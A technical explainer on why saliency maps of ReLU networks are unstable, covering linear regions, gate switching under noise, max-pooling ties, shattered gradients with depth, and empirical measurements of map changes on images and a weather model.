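The two sides of the line $x_1 = x_2$ have different formulas for the output. Near the two inputs they are

$$f = 8x_1 - 6x_2 + 2 \ \ (a_2 \text{ on}), \qquad f = x_1 + x_2 + 2 \ \ (a_2 \text{ off}).$$

The two formulas differ by $7(x_1 - x_2) = 7 z_2$. The unit switches exactly where $z_2 = 0$, so the formulas agree there. The same argument works for any ReLU. Its output is close to zero just before it switches off and zero afterwards, so the later layers receive nearly the same signal on either side. But the gradient depends on how fast the unit's output changes with its input, and that rate drops abruptly from $1$ to $0$.

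On the straight line between the two inputs, the output drops by $0.35$ before the switch at the midpoint, $(0.975,\ 0.975)$, then stays at $3.95$ up to $(0.95,\ 1)$. The slope along the boundary is the same on both sides, because the gradient jumps perpendicular to the boundary. A network's score can therefore change slope sharply without a break, so similar scores for two images don't show that their saliency maps are similar.

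### Linear regions

The list of all the gate values at an input is its activation pattern. Inputs with the same pattern form a linear region, where the network is a single affine function and the saliency map is constant. The worked network has four hidden units and so $2^4 = 16$ conceivable patterns, but only six of them occupy a region of the plane:

| Where | Units on | Saliency map |
|---|---|---|
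| $x_1 + x_2 > 0$, $x_1 > x_2$, $2x_2 < x_1 + 1$ | all four | $(8, -6)$ |
| $x_1 > x_2$, $2x_2 > x_1 + 1$ | $a_1, a_2, b_1$ | $(6, -2)$ |
| $x_2 > x_1$, $0 < x_1 + x_2 < 2$ | $a_1, b_1, b_2$ | $(1, 1)$ |
| $x_2 > x_1$, $x_1 + x_2 > 2$ | $a_1, b_1$ | $(2, 2)$ |
| $x_1 > x_2$, $x_1 + x_2 < 0$ | $a_2, b_1, b_2$ | $(7, -7)$ |
| $x_2 > x_1$, $x_1 + x_2 < 0$ | $b_2$ | $(0, 0)$ |

The network has only these six maps away from the boundaries. First-layer units switch along straight lines, but the boundary of $b_2$ bends. It follows $2x_2 = x_1 + 1$ while $a_2$ is on and $x_1 + x_2 = 2$ while $a_2$ is off. The two pieces meet at $(1, 1)$, close to both of the inputs compared above.

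Each region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Finkel and colleagues explain that once the earlier gates are fixed, every pre-activation is a linear function of the input, so a finite list of linear inequalities defines the region. If two images have the same activation pattern, every blend of the two therefore has the same pattern and the same saliency map.

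The region margin is the distance from an input to the nearest boundary of its region. Inside a region each pre-activation is affine, and an affine function with value $z$ and gradient $\nabla z$ reaches zero at a distance of $|z| / \lVert \nabla z \rVert$. The margin is the smallest such distance over all hidden units:

$$\text{margin}(x) = \min_j \frac{|z_j(x)|}{\lVert \nabla z_j(x) \rVert} .$$

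At $(1,\ 0.95)$ the ratios are

- $1.95/\sqrt2 \approx 1.38$ for $a_1$,
- $0.05/\sqrt2 \approx 0.035$ for $a_2$,
- $2.05/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.65$ for $b_1$,
- $0.20/\sqrt{20} \approx 0.045$ for $b_2$.

The margin is $0.035$. Dividing by the gradient cancels any rescaling of the unit, so multiplying the weights into $a_2$ by ten left the distance unchanged.

Only the smallest ratio is guaranteed to be a true distance, because no other gate can switch before the input has moved that far. The ratio for $b_2$ gives a switch at $(0.98,\ 0.99)$, but $a_2$ switches off before the input reaches that point. This changes the formula for $u_2$, which is $0.03$ there, so $b_2$ is still on.

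### How far away is the nearest boundary?

Larger networks have more units and therefore more boundaries, so the margin should shrink as networks grow. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, studied how fast it shrinks in fully connected networks with random weights. They define the boundary as the set of inputs where the network's gradient is discontinuous, so a unit's switch counts only if an active path leads from that unit to the output. They prove that the average distance from a random input to the nearest boundary is at least a constant divided by the number of units.

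The theorem assumes that the weights and biases come from continuous distributions and are independent of each other, that no bias has its probability concentrated too tightly around one value, and that the gradients of the pre-activations stay bounded on average. The last condition holds for ReLU networks with the usual random starting weights, but the bound on the gradients grows with the sum of $1/n_j$ over the hidden layers, where $n_j$ is the width of layer $j$. The guarantee is therefore weaker for deep, narrow networks.

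The proof starts from the total area of the boundaries, which on average is proportional to the number of units. A shell of thickness $\varepsilon$ around them has a volume of roughly $\varepsilon$ times that area. If $\varepsilon$ is a small constant divided by the number of units, the shell fills only a small part of the input space, so most inputs are at least $\varepsilon$ from a boundary.

This gives only a minimum for the average distance, so the actual average could shrink more slowly. Measurements suggest that it does shrink that fast. Hanin and Rolnick trained networks on handwritten digits to between 95% and 98% accuracy and computed the distance at 10,000 random points. Throughout training, the average stayed between about $0.4$ and $1.5$ divided by the number of units, rising early and then falling. Points from the training or test images gave similar results. In one small network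 where they plotted the individual distances, these ranged over many orders of magnitude, so the average is a poor guide to the distance for a particular image. Many inputs must be far closer to a boundary than the average.

They also counted regions along straight lines through the origin and a training image. The count stayed close to the number of units, although the theoretical maximum is exponential. They prove that, for a random network, the expected number of regions on a line segment is proportional to the segment's length times the number of units. This fits what Smilkov and colleagues saw when they gradually added noise to a photograph, which moved the image along a straight line and presumably across one boundary after another. Some training methods try to push these boundaries away from the data.

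### Random noise

The margin measures the shortest way to a switch, but random noise rarely points that way. For a first-layer unit with weights $w$, the chance of a switch is easy to compute. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every feature. The pre-activation then changes by a weighted sum of Gaussian variables, which is itself Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma \lVert w \rVert$. The gate switches if this change carries $z$ across zero, so

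$$P(\text{switch}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{|z|}{\sigma \lVert w \rVert}\right),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below $t$. Since $|z|/\lVert w\rVert$ is the distance to the unit's boundary, only the ratio of that distance to the noise level matters.

For $a_2$ at $(1,\ 0.95)$ with $\sigma = 0.05$, the ratio is $0.05/(0.05\sqrt2) \approx 0.71$ and the probability is about $0.24$. The probability falls to $0.04$ at $\sigma = 0.02$ and to $0.0002$ at $\sigma = 0.01$. Larger noise raises the probability towards one half but never above it, because a very noisy pre-activation is almost equally likely to have either sign.

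For a single unit, then, there is a noise level below which a switch practically never happens. A large layer has no such level, because some of its units are always close to their boundaries. Suppose that near zero the layer has $\rho$ units per unit of signed distance. Adding up the switching probabilities gives

$$\text{expected switches} \approx \rho\,\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.8\,\rho\,\sigma .$$

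With $100$ units spread evenly between $-1$ and $1$, $\rho$ is $50$, and noise of $0.05$ switches about two of them on average. Halving the noise halves this average. The average is the same even when the units' noise is correlated, as it will be if they share inputs.

Hanin and Rolnick's measurements suggest that the nearest boundary in the digit network with $1{,}500$ hidden units is between $0.0003$ and $0.001$ away from the input. If that boundary belongs to a first-layer unit, noise of $0.01$ per pixel switches the unit at least 46% of the time.

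In later layers the noise is no longer exactly Gaussian, because it has passed through gates that may have switched. The worked network is small enough that we can include this effect. At $\sigma = 0.05$, about 74% of noisy copies of $(1,\ 0.95)$ keep the map $(8, -6)$. Another 18% have $(1, 1)$, 6% have $(2, 2)$, and 2% have $(6, -2)$. The unit $b_2$ switches off in about 7% of the copies. Treating its pre-activation as a single linear function would give 19%, because this ignores how often $a_2$ switches first.

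A convolution follows the same rule as any other first-layer unit. Essafouri and colleagues derive that independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$ gives every pre-activation in the layer a noise variance of

$$\sigma^2 \lVert K \rVert^2 ,$$

where $\lVert K \rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared weights in the filter $K$. The filter $(2, -1)$ multiplies the noise level by $\sqrt5 \approx 2.24$ at every position. Neighbouring positions share pixels, so their noise is not independent: for this filter the correlation between neighbours is $-0.4$. The derivation assumes independent noise at the layer's input, which is true of the first layer but generally not of later ones.

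### Does noise open spurious paths?

Essafouri and colleagues argue that noise makes inactive units fire and thereby opens "structurally incorrect gradient paths". Their argument uses the average output of a ReLU whose pre-activation is $z$ plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation $s$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(z + \eta)\big] = z\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{z}{s}\right) + s\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{z}{s}\right),$$

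where $\varphi$ is the standard Gaussian density. This average is positive even when $z$ is negative and the unit is off without noise. They call such outputs phantom activations and conclude that the unit's gate now lets the gradient through to irrelevant parts of the input.

The formula is right, but the conclusion goes too far. A positive average output means only that the unit is on in some of the noisy copies. Consider $a_2$ at $(0.95,\ 1)$, where $z = -0.05$, with $\sigma = 0.05$ and so $s \approx 0.071$. The average output is about $0.010$, but in 76% of the copies the output is still exactly zero and the paths through the unit are still off. In the other 24% the unit is on, with an average output of about $0.042$. The formula is positive for every $z$, even at $z = -5s$, where the unit is on in fewer than one copy in three million.

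The average output doesn't show whether noise has opened or closed the gates. At $(1,\ 0.95)$ the same unit has $z = 0.05$ and is on. Noise raises its average output from $0.050$ to $0.060$, the same increase of $0.010$, but here noise can only close the gate. The fraction of copies in which the gate is open, $\Phi(z/s)$, is more useful, and is also the derivative of the average output with respect to $z$. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń, 2025) builds a softer kind of map from this expected gate.

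In a copy where $a_2$ is on, the paths through it contribute to the network's derivative at that copy, so it is also doubtful that the new paths are incorrect. They are spurious only as a description of the original input. It is still true that noise opens some paths and closes others, and this alone can make a noisy copy's map differ from the original map.

### Switches in max pooling

When a ReLU switches off, its paths disappear from the sum, whereas a max-pooling unit that switches replaces one set of paths with another. Suppose a network applies the filter $(2, -1)$ again, giving $h_1 = 2x_1 - x_2$ and $h_2 = 2x_2 - x_3$, and outputs the larger of the two. At $(1.01,\ 1,\ 1)$, $h_1$ is $1.02$ and $h_2$ is $1.00$, so the map is $(2, -1, 0)$. Lowering $x_1$ to $0.99$ reduces $h_1$ to $0.98$, which makes $h_2$ the larger and changes the map to $(0, 2, -1)$. The output has fallen from $1.02$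 to $1.00$, and the pattern in the map has moved one place to the right.

In general, if the winner changes from $v_1$ to $v_2$, the gradient jumps by

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial m}\,\big(\nabla v_2 - \nabla v_1\big),$$

where $m$ is the pooling unit's output. The score stays continuous because $v_1 = v_2$ at the moment of the switch. The deciding quantity is the gap between the two largest values, however large the values themselves are. When both are linear in the input, with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, Gaussian noise puts $v_2$ above $v_1$ with probability

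$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{v_1 - v_2}{\sigma \lVert w_1 - w_2 \rVert}\right).$$

In the example, the gap is $0.02$ and $\lVert w_1 - w_2 \rVert$ is $\sqrt{14}$, so noise of only $0.01$ changes the saliency map in about 30% of copies of the input. To cover pooling, the region margin must also include the distance to these ties.

Essafouri and colleagues see this as a reason why noise shifts saliency maps as well as making them fainter or stronger, since a spike of background noise can exceed the true signal and draw the gradient away from the object. However, one pooling unit can move the signal only within its own window, which for a $2 \times 2$ window means one position along each axis. In the first pooling layer this may be a single pixel, but each pooling layer halves the resolution, so at the input to the fifth, neighbouring positions are $16$ pixels apart. Larger shifts need switches in the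 deeper layers or in several layers together.

### Pre-activations of exactly zero

Software must assign the gate a value when the input is exactly on a boundary. In the worked network, $z_2 = 0$ at $(0.975,\ 0.975)$. The map there is $(1, 1)$ if $a_2$ counts as off and $(8, -6)$ if it counts as on. A gate of one half would give $(4.5, -2.5)$, which differs from the maps on both sides of the boundary.

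The JAX documentation states the usual convention, a gate of $0$ at the kink of a ReLU. The PyTorch documentation gives a general rule for convex functions, which is to use the possible slope with the smallest absolute value at a kink. For a ReLU, the possible slopes run from $0$ to $1$, so this rule also gives $0$.

In exact arithmetic, the value used for ReLU's derivative at zero hardly matters. Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues (2021), in *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation*, recall a theorem that backpropagation returns the true gradient for all settings of the weights except a set of volume zero, whatever value the software uses there. But computers round numbers, so a pre-activation can come out as exactly zero. The researchers trained two copies of a network from the same starting weights, one with the derivative at zero set to $0$ and the other with it set to $1$.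 The copies first differed at step 65, when a pre-activation in the first hidden layer was exactly zero. In 64-bit arithmetic the difference disappeared, while in 16-bit arithmetic every set of random weights they tried was affected. These tests concern gradients with respect to the weights, over whole batches or data sets. A saliency map involves a single input, so there are fewer chances for a pre-activation to be exactly zero.

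Not all exact zeros come from rounding. In the worked network, $u_1$ is zero throughout the region where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are both off, because $b_1$ has no bias. This zero is harmless because every path through $b_1$ already passes through a unit that is off.

At a kink, the value that backpropagation returns can lie outside the range of slopes around it. Boustany (2024), in *On the numerical reliability of nonsmooth autodiff*, gives the example

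$$2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \tfrac13\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x),$$

whose slope is $\tfrac13$ to the left of zero and $2$ to the right. At zero, both gates count as off and backpropagation returns $0$. The result also depends on how someone writes the program, as Purdue University's *Automatic Differentiation Can Produce Wrong Gradients* points out: two programs for the same function can return different gradients at the same kink.

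Ties in max pooling are easier to produce because areas of uniform colour create them. According to Boustany, the standard libraries send the whole backward signal to the first of the tied positions. For four equal values, this gives derivatives of $(1, 0, 0, 0)$, whereas averaging over ties gives each position $0.25$. The standard rule would therefore favour the same corner of every tied window on the plain background of a scanned digit. Because the tied values are equal, even very faint noise can send the signal to any of the tied positions.

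## Why are gradients less stable in deeper networks?

A path through fifty layers can switch off at any of them when the input changes, so it is less likely to stay active than a path through two layers. Two inputs therefore share a smaller fraction of their active paths in a deeper network, and their saliency maps are less similar. Balduzzi and colleagues called this problem "shattered gradients", meaning input gradients that vary so quickly between nearby inputs that they resemble noise.

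### From Brownian motion to white noise

To study the effect in isolation, they used untrained networks with one input, one output and 200 ReLUs in each hidden layer. They computed the derivative $df/dx$ at 256 evenly spaced points between $-2$ and $2$. In a linear network, all 256 values would be equal.

With one hidden layer, the derivative wanders like Brownian motion, the path of a particle jostled by random collisions. The sum over paths explains why. Every weight into the hidden layer is $1$, so unit $i$ is on when $x$ exceeds a threshold $b_i$, and

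$$\frac{df}{dx} = \sum_{i\,:\,b_i < x} w_i .$$

As $x$ grows, the units switch on one after another, and each adds an independent random weight $w_i$ to the derivative. The derivative is therefore a random walk, which converges to Brownian motion as the layer gets wider. Derivatives at neighbouring points share most of their terms. If 90 units are on at one point, and the same 90 plus 10 more are on at another, the two derivatives have a correlation of $\sqrt{90/100} \approx 0.95$.

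With 24 layers, the derivative looked like white noise, in which values at neighbouring points are unrelated. This network also centred each layer's signals on zero, which affects the result. A 50-layer network with skip connections and batch normalisation fell between the two. Its derivatives at neighbouring points were still correlated, whereas those of a plain 50-layer network were indistinguishable from white noise.

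### Counting the paths that two inputs share

Balduzzi and colleagues then proved how fast the correlation falls. Their theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The network is fully connected, with $L$ layers of $N$ ReLUs, and its output is the sum of the last layer.
- The weights are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance $2/N$, a standard choice for starting to train a ReLU network.
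- At each input, half of the units in every layer are on.
- For any two inputs, a quarter of the units in every layer are on at both, as if a separate coin toss had set each gate at each input.
- The gates stay fixed while one averages over the weights, although in a real network the weights determine the gates.

Write the derivative at $x$ and at a second input $x'$ as sums over paths, multiply them, and average over the random weights:

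$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{\partial f(x')}{\partial x_i}\right] = \sum_{p}\sum_{q} \mathbb{E}[W_p W_q]\;\Gamma_p(x)\,\Gamma_q(x') .$$

Two different paths differ in at least one weight. That weight appears only once in the product $W_pW_q$ and has mean zero, so the product averages to zero. Only the terms with $p = q$ remain, and only for paths that are on at both inputs. Each of these paths has an average squared weight of $(2/N)^L$.

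A feature has $(N/4)^L$ paths that are on at both inputs, so the covariance is $(N/4)^L (2/N)^L = 1/2^L$. At a single input, $(N/2)^L$ paths are on, which gives a variance of $1$. The correlation is the ratio of the two, the fraction of one input's active paths that are also active at the other:

$$\text{correlation} = \frac{(N/4)^L}{(N/2)^L} = \frac{1}{2^L} .$$

For example, if a network has two layers of four units and each input turns on two units per layer, there are four active paths from each feature. The two inputs share one active unit per layer, so they share one of these paths and the correlation is $1/4$. With ten layers, it is about $0.001$.

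### Nearby inputs

The coin-toss assumption describes two unrelated images, but the instability of saliency maps involves an image and a slightly changed copy. Martens, Ballard and colleagues (2021) object in *Rapid training of deep neural networks without skip connections or normalization layers* that when two inputs are nearly identical, the fraction of units active for both is much closer to a half than to a quarter, especially in early layers.

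The exact fraction depends on the correlation $c$ between a unit's pre-activations at the two inputs. Without biases, a first-layer unit is on at $x$ if its random weight vector points to the same side as $x$. If the angle between the inputs is $\theta = \arccos c$, the directions that are on the right side of both inputs span an angle of $\pi - \theta$ out of $2\pi$. A unit that is on at $x$ is therefore also on at $x'$ with probability

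$$\frac{(\pi - \theta)/2\pi}{1/2} = 1 - \frac{\theta}{\pi} = \frac12 + \frac{\arcsin c}{\pi} .$$

This is the factor by which each layer reduces the gradient correlation. Liu and Hui (2023), in *ReLU soothes the NTK condition number and accelerates optimization*, prove that the same factor applies to gradients with respect to the weights in infinitely wide networks. The factor is $1/2$ at $c = 0$, as in the theorem, and about $0.955$ at $c = 0.99$. In the second case, a layer turns off fewer than one in twenty of the shared paths, but fifty such layers reduce the correlation to $0.955^{50} \approx 0.10$.

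That figure is an illustration, because $c$ changes from layer to layer. Liu and Hui give the rule for wide networks without biases:

$$c_{\text{next}} = \left(1 - \frac{\theta}{\pi}\right) c + \frac{\sin\theta}{\pi} .$$

Starting from $0.99$, $c$ rises to $0.9903$ after one layer and to about $0.997$ after fifty. The gates at the two inputs agree more and more often, so the gradient correlation falls more slowly:

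| Hidden layers | $c$ fixed at 0 | $c$ fixed at 0.99 | $c$ starts at 0.99 and changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| 50 | $10^{-15}$ | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 200 | $10^{-60}$ | 0.0001 | 0.015 |

A correlation of $0.99$ corresponds to noise about 14% as large as the image's typical pixel value. With 2% noise, the gradient correlation after fifty layers would still be about $0.74$. So the size of the input change strongly affects how badly gradients shatter at a given depth.

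### Normalisation makes the decay exponential

In a plain network without normalisation, $c$ approaches $1$ whatever the two inputs are. Martens and colleagues calculate that after 100 layers even two opposite inputs produce signals with a correlation of at least $0.996$. Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau (2019), in *On the Impact of the Activation Function on Deep Neural Networks Training*, prove that the remaining gap shrinks as

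$$1 - c \approx \frac{9\pi^2}{2\ell^2}$$

at layer $\ell$. The angle is then about $3\pi/\ell$ and the factor for that layer about $1 - 3/\ell$. Multiplying these factors gives a gradient correlation that falls roughly as $1/L^3$. This is still a steep decline, but a polynomial one, so the exponential rate of the theorem is too pessimistic for such networks.

The theorem fits networks with batch normalisation better than networks without it. Balduzzi and colleagues measured the gates in 100 random networks with 100 units per layer. With batch normalisation, a quarter of the units were on at both of two distinct inputs, as they had assumed. Without it, the fraction rose with depth, and by layer 50 most units were either on for every input or off for every input. The centring in batch normalisation keeps each unit on for some inputs and off for others.

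Normalisation may make gradients even less stable for nearby inputs. *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization* (Yang, Pennington and colleagues, 2019) shows that batch normalisation makes gradients grow exponentially with depth in untrained networks without skip connections. Since normalisation also keeps the size of the signals constant, growing gradients imply that two nearby inputs move apart from layer to layer, so $c$ falls where it would otherwise rise.

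### What skip connections change

Skip connections add paths with fewer gates. Take $L$ residual blocks of one random ReLU layer each, and suppose that a gate that is on at $x$ is also on at $x'$ with probability $r$. A path through $k$ of the blocks stays on with probability $r^k$. There are $\binom{L}{k}$ ways to choose those blocks, and with weights of variance $2/N$ each choice contributes equally to the variance of the gradient. The correlation is therefore

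$$\frac{1}{2^L}\sum_{k=0}^{L} \binom{L}{k} r^k = \left(\frac{1+r}{2}\right)^{L} .$$

With coin-toss gates, $r = 1/2$ and the correlation is $(3/4)^L$, the value Balduzzi and colleagues prove for residual networks without normalisation. With $r = 0.955$ and fifty blocks, the correlation is $0.32$ for the residual network and $0.10$ for the plain network. The residual network's correlation decays more slowly but still exponentially, and the variance of its gradient doubles with every block.

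Batch normalisation speeds up shattering in a plain network but slows it down in a residual one. It rescales the input to each ReLU layer, so each block adds a variance of only $1$ to the signal on the skip connection. After $l$ blocks, the variance of that signal is about $l$. Each later block therefore contributes a smaller share of the total, and paths through many blocks count for less. As a result, the correlation falls only as $1/\sqrt{L}$. Multiplying each block's ReLU layer by a small constant $\beta$ keeps the correlation higher still. For 100 layers, the theory gives a correlation of $0.1$ with $\beta = 1$ and $0.7$ with $\beta = 0.1$.

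The correlation can stop falling with depth. If the ReLU layer in each of $L$ blocks contributes $1/L$ of the variance and the skip connection contributes the rest, the correlation tends to $1/\sqrt{e} \approx 0.61$ as $L$ goes to infinity, but each layer then barely changes its input.

Convolutional networks showed the same pattern on photographs. Balduzzi and colleagues built networks of 2 to 50 layers with batch normalisation and computed the input gradients for batches of 256 small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. They measured how closely each batch of gradients resembled a matrix of random numbers. The resemblance grew much faster with depth in networks without skip connections than in networks with them.

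Skip connections reduce the share of the gradient that a gate switch affects. They don't seem to make switches rarer. In a small test, *Computing Linear Regions in Neural Networks with Skip Connections* (2025) compared networks of five hidden layers with four units each and found more linear regions in those with skip connections at every stage of training.

Gates can even switch without changing the gradient. Balduzzi and colleagues pair each unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ with a partner $\mathrm{ReLU}(-z)$ and initialize their outgoing weights to $w$ and $-w$. The route from $z$ through the first unit has weight $w$, and the route through its partner has weight $(-1)(-w) = w$. Exactly one of the two is on, so when $z$ changes sign, one route replaces another of equal weight. The network is linear until training changes the paired weights so that they are no longer opposite. Networks that started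 this way trained about as well as residual networks at depths of up to 198 layers, while ordinary ReLU networks of that depth did worse than a linear classifier.

### Trained networks

All these formulas assume random weights. Training makes the weights depend on one another, so the products for different paths may no longer average to zero. Balduzzi and colleagues expected shattering to decrease during training but did not measure it. Yang and colleagues found that the gradients in their batch-normalised networks varied far less in size after a single training step, so the initial gradients can be a poor guide to later ones. Research on explanations nevertheless treats shattering as an established cause of noisy maps in trained networks, and Hill and colleagues, for instance, call it "well-known".

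No published study seems to measure how the correlation between input gradients changes with depth in trained networks, but several measure something close to it. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, examined which paths carry the gradient in a trained residual network of 54 blocks. They sent the backward signal through $k$ randomly chosen blocks, let it skip the others, and measured its size at the input, repeating this 1,000 times for each $k$. The size fell roughly exponentially with $k$. They then multiplied it by the number of paths of each length and found that almost all the gradient came from paths through 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of all paths.

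Each block has two layers of ReLUs, so these paths pass through 10 to 34 gates. If each gate stayed on with probability $0.955$ when the input changed, 21% to 63% of these paths would stay active, compared with 0.7% of the paths through all 54 blocks. However, the estimate by Veit and colleagues adds up the gradient sizes of paths and ignores cancellation between them. They also did not compare gradients at different inputs.

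Training also changes which paths two inputs share. In *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel*, Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020) count the paths that are on for both inputs, the same quantity that determines the correlation in the random case. They trained a network with 100 units per layer to tell handwritten 4s from 7s and computed these overlaps for 200 images. The overlaps fitted the labels better as training went on, but the paper reports a summary score, not the fraction of shared paths.

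In another experiment, they froze the gates of a trained network and trained new weights from scratch. The resulting network classified 79.7% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 80.3% for ordinary training and 67.1% with gates from a random network, so the gates of a trained network are far from random.

Two different digits can produce nearly the same pattern of on and off units in a trained network. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) finds the typical pattern for each digit, and each overlaps by 93% to 98% with the pattern of the most similar other digit. Coin tosses would produce an overlap of about 50%, but the count includes units that are off for both digits, and these carry no paths.

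The evidence on depth comes from gradients with respect to the weights. *The Impact of Neural Network Overparameterization on Gradient Confusion* (2019) compares the directions of these gradients at the end of training on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. The gradients still conflicted more as networks got deeper when the networks had only skip connections or only batch normalisation, but conflict stayed relatively low even in very deep networks that had both. *Is Batch Norm unique?* (2020) finds that most normalisation methods avoid such conflict in the first 2,000 training steps of a 26-layer residual network.

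The ranking of architectures matches the theory, but conflicting weight gradients don't always come from different paths. A weight's gradient is the backward signal multiplied by the activation the weight receives, so two images can have conflicting weight gradients because their activations differ, even if the paths above that layer are the same.

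## How far do saliency maps move when the input is perturbed?

The theory of shattered gradients assumes random weights, so researchers have to measure how far the maps of trained networks move. Some add random noise to an input and compare the maps before and after. Others search for the small perturbation that changes the map most while leaving the network's output almost unchanged. Random noise is closer to ordinary use, where two photographs of the same scene always differ slightly, while the search comes closer to the worst case, in which the map usually changes far more.

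### Measuring the change

The earlier max-pooling example can illustrate the usual measures. Lowering $x_1$ from $1.01$ to $0.99$ changed the map from $(2, -1, 0)$ to $(0, 2, -1)$, which is the same pattern shifted one pixel to the right.

- The **local Lipschitz estimate** divides the change in the map by the change in the input, and takes the largest ratio over all small perturbations:

$$\max_{\lVert\varepsilon\rVert \le \delta} \frac{\lVert M(x+\varepsilon) - M(x)\rVert}{\lVert\varepsilon\rVert} .$$

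- **Rank correlation** orders the features by importance in each map and compares the two orders. It is $1$ for identical orders, about $0$ for unrelated ones and $-1$ for reversed ones. Spearman's version correlates the ranks. Kendall's version takes the fraction of feature pairs that keep their order and subtracts the fraction that reverse it.
- **Top-$k$ overlap** is the share of the $k$ most important features that the two maps have in common.
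- **Centre displacement** treats the absolute values in a map as weights, computes their centre of mass, and measures how far it moves.

| Measure | Result in the example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz ratio for this pair | 187 | where in the image the change occurs |
| Spearman's rank correlation | −0.5 | the size of the values, and how far apart the pixels are |
| Top-1 overlap | 0 | everything outside the top $k$, and how far the top pixels moved |
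| Centre displacement | 1 pixel | changes that balance out around the centre |

In a ReLU network, the saliency map is constant inside each region and jumps at the boundary, so the Lipschitz estimate can change abruptly with $\delta$. For the worked network at $(1,\ 0.95)$, the estimate is $0$ if $\delta$ is below the region margin of $0.035$ and $280$ if $\delta$ is above it. At $(1,\ 0.99)$, five times closer to the same boundary, the same jump gives $1{,}400$. A high value can therefore mean either that the map changes a lot or that the input is near a boundary. The true maximum is also hard to find, so researchers try a few random perturbations. Essafouri and colleagues use seven. On a large grid, random perturbations all have nearly the same length, so this amounts to reporting the largest of seven changes in the map.

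Rank correlation weights every feature equally. Most pixels in a photograph matter little, and their almost arbitrary order can lower the correlation even if the map's bright region stays in place. Top-$k$ overlap avoids this problem but needs to be compared with chance. Two unrelated maps share on average $k/n$ of their top $k$ features, where $n$ is the number of features. This is 2% for the top 1,000 pixels of a $224 \times 224$ image, but 33% for the top 1,000 of the 3,072 colour values in a $32 \times 32$ image.

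Centre displacement can miss a large change. If all the weight is on the middle pixel and half of it moves to each end, the centre does not move. The measure can also show movement where there is none, because adding a small, equal weight to every pixel shifts the centre towards the middle of the image.

### Random noise on photographs

Smilkov and colleagues provided early evidence by gradually changing a photograph into a slightly noisy copy and plotting the derivatives of Inception v3, a large convolutional network, with respect to one pixel. The derivatives swing along the way, but each is plotted as a fraction of the map's largest entry. That entry also varies, which may account for some of the swings.

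The plot covers one pixel in one photograph. Smilkov and colleagues offered it to support the conjecture that much of the visible noise in saliency maps comes from "essentially meaningless local variations in partial derivatives", and they asked for further evidence. They did not rule out that the scattered bright pixels are important to the network.

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) tested 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network, classified correctly. As a baseline for their attacks, they randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by a fixed amount. When that amount was 8, on a scale from 0 to 255, the saliency maps of the original and perturbed images shared on average less than 30% of their top 1,000 pixels. This held for the gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a method that traces differences from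 a reference input back through the network.

An overlap of 30% is low, but far more than the 2% expected by chance. The noise mainly changed small patches and left the overall shape of the maps largely intact. Other pixels in the same part of the image had evidently replaced many of the top ones. The noise would therefore make little difference to someone using the map to find the object, but it would change the result for anyone relying on individual pixels.

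Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, added Gaussian noise to all 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. They compared the maps by Pearson correlation, which uses the values themselves instead of their ranks. At noise levels between 0.5% and 2.5% of the input range, accuracy fell only mildly but the maps changed a great deal. At 2.5%, the average correlations between the original and the noisy map were

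- 0.32 for the gradient,
- 0.44 for gradient times input,
- 0.53 for integrated gradients,
- 0.78 for guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals on the way back,
- 0.91 for a version of layer-wise relevance propagation that mostly uses positive weights.

The plain saliency map was the least stable of the five. Part of the advantage of gradient times input probably comes from multiplying both gradients by nearly the same image. Stability also doesn't prove quality, since a map that didn't depend on the network at all would score a perfect 1. Dombrowski and colleagues point to earlier tests in which some good-looking attributions barely changed when the model was changed.

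For comparison, Sarpong and Commey cite a study of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the attributions that different methods gave for the same prediction had a median rank correlation below 0.5. So changing the method can substantially change an explanation even when the input stays the same.

### Random noise in a weather model

Essafouri and colleagues measured how far saliency maps moved in kilometres. Their model forecasts the weather over France one hour ahead, on a grid of $512 \times 640$ points about 2.5 km apart, with 21 quantities such as wind and temperature at each point. They selected 100 heavy-rain events over Paris from 2023. The maps show how the average rain forecast for the Paris area depends on the west–east wind at a pressure of 250 hPa, roughly the height of the jet stream.

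They then added independent Gaussian noise to this wind field at every grid point, computed a new map, and recorded how far the map's centre and its highest peak had moved. The standard deviation of the noise ranged from 10% to 100% of the difference between the field's highest and lowest values. For forecasts five hours ahead, they fed the model's output back in as its next input and differentiated through all five steps.

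With noise below 40% of the range, the centre of the saliency map moved by 10 to 15 km on average, or four to six grid points, while the forecast error grew by less than 1%. The map's peak moved further. Its displacement levelled off at about 32 km in one-hour forecasts as the noise increased, and reached 115 km in five-hour forecasts. The forecast error still grew by less than 1.5% at both lead times.

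The forecast can change by more than the growth in its error suggests. If the change caused by the noise is uncorrelated with the existing error, their squares add. A 1% growth in error then corresponds to a forecast change of about 14% of the typical error, since $\sqrt{1.01^2 - 1} \approx 0.14$. That is still modest compared with a saliency peak that moves 13 grid points.

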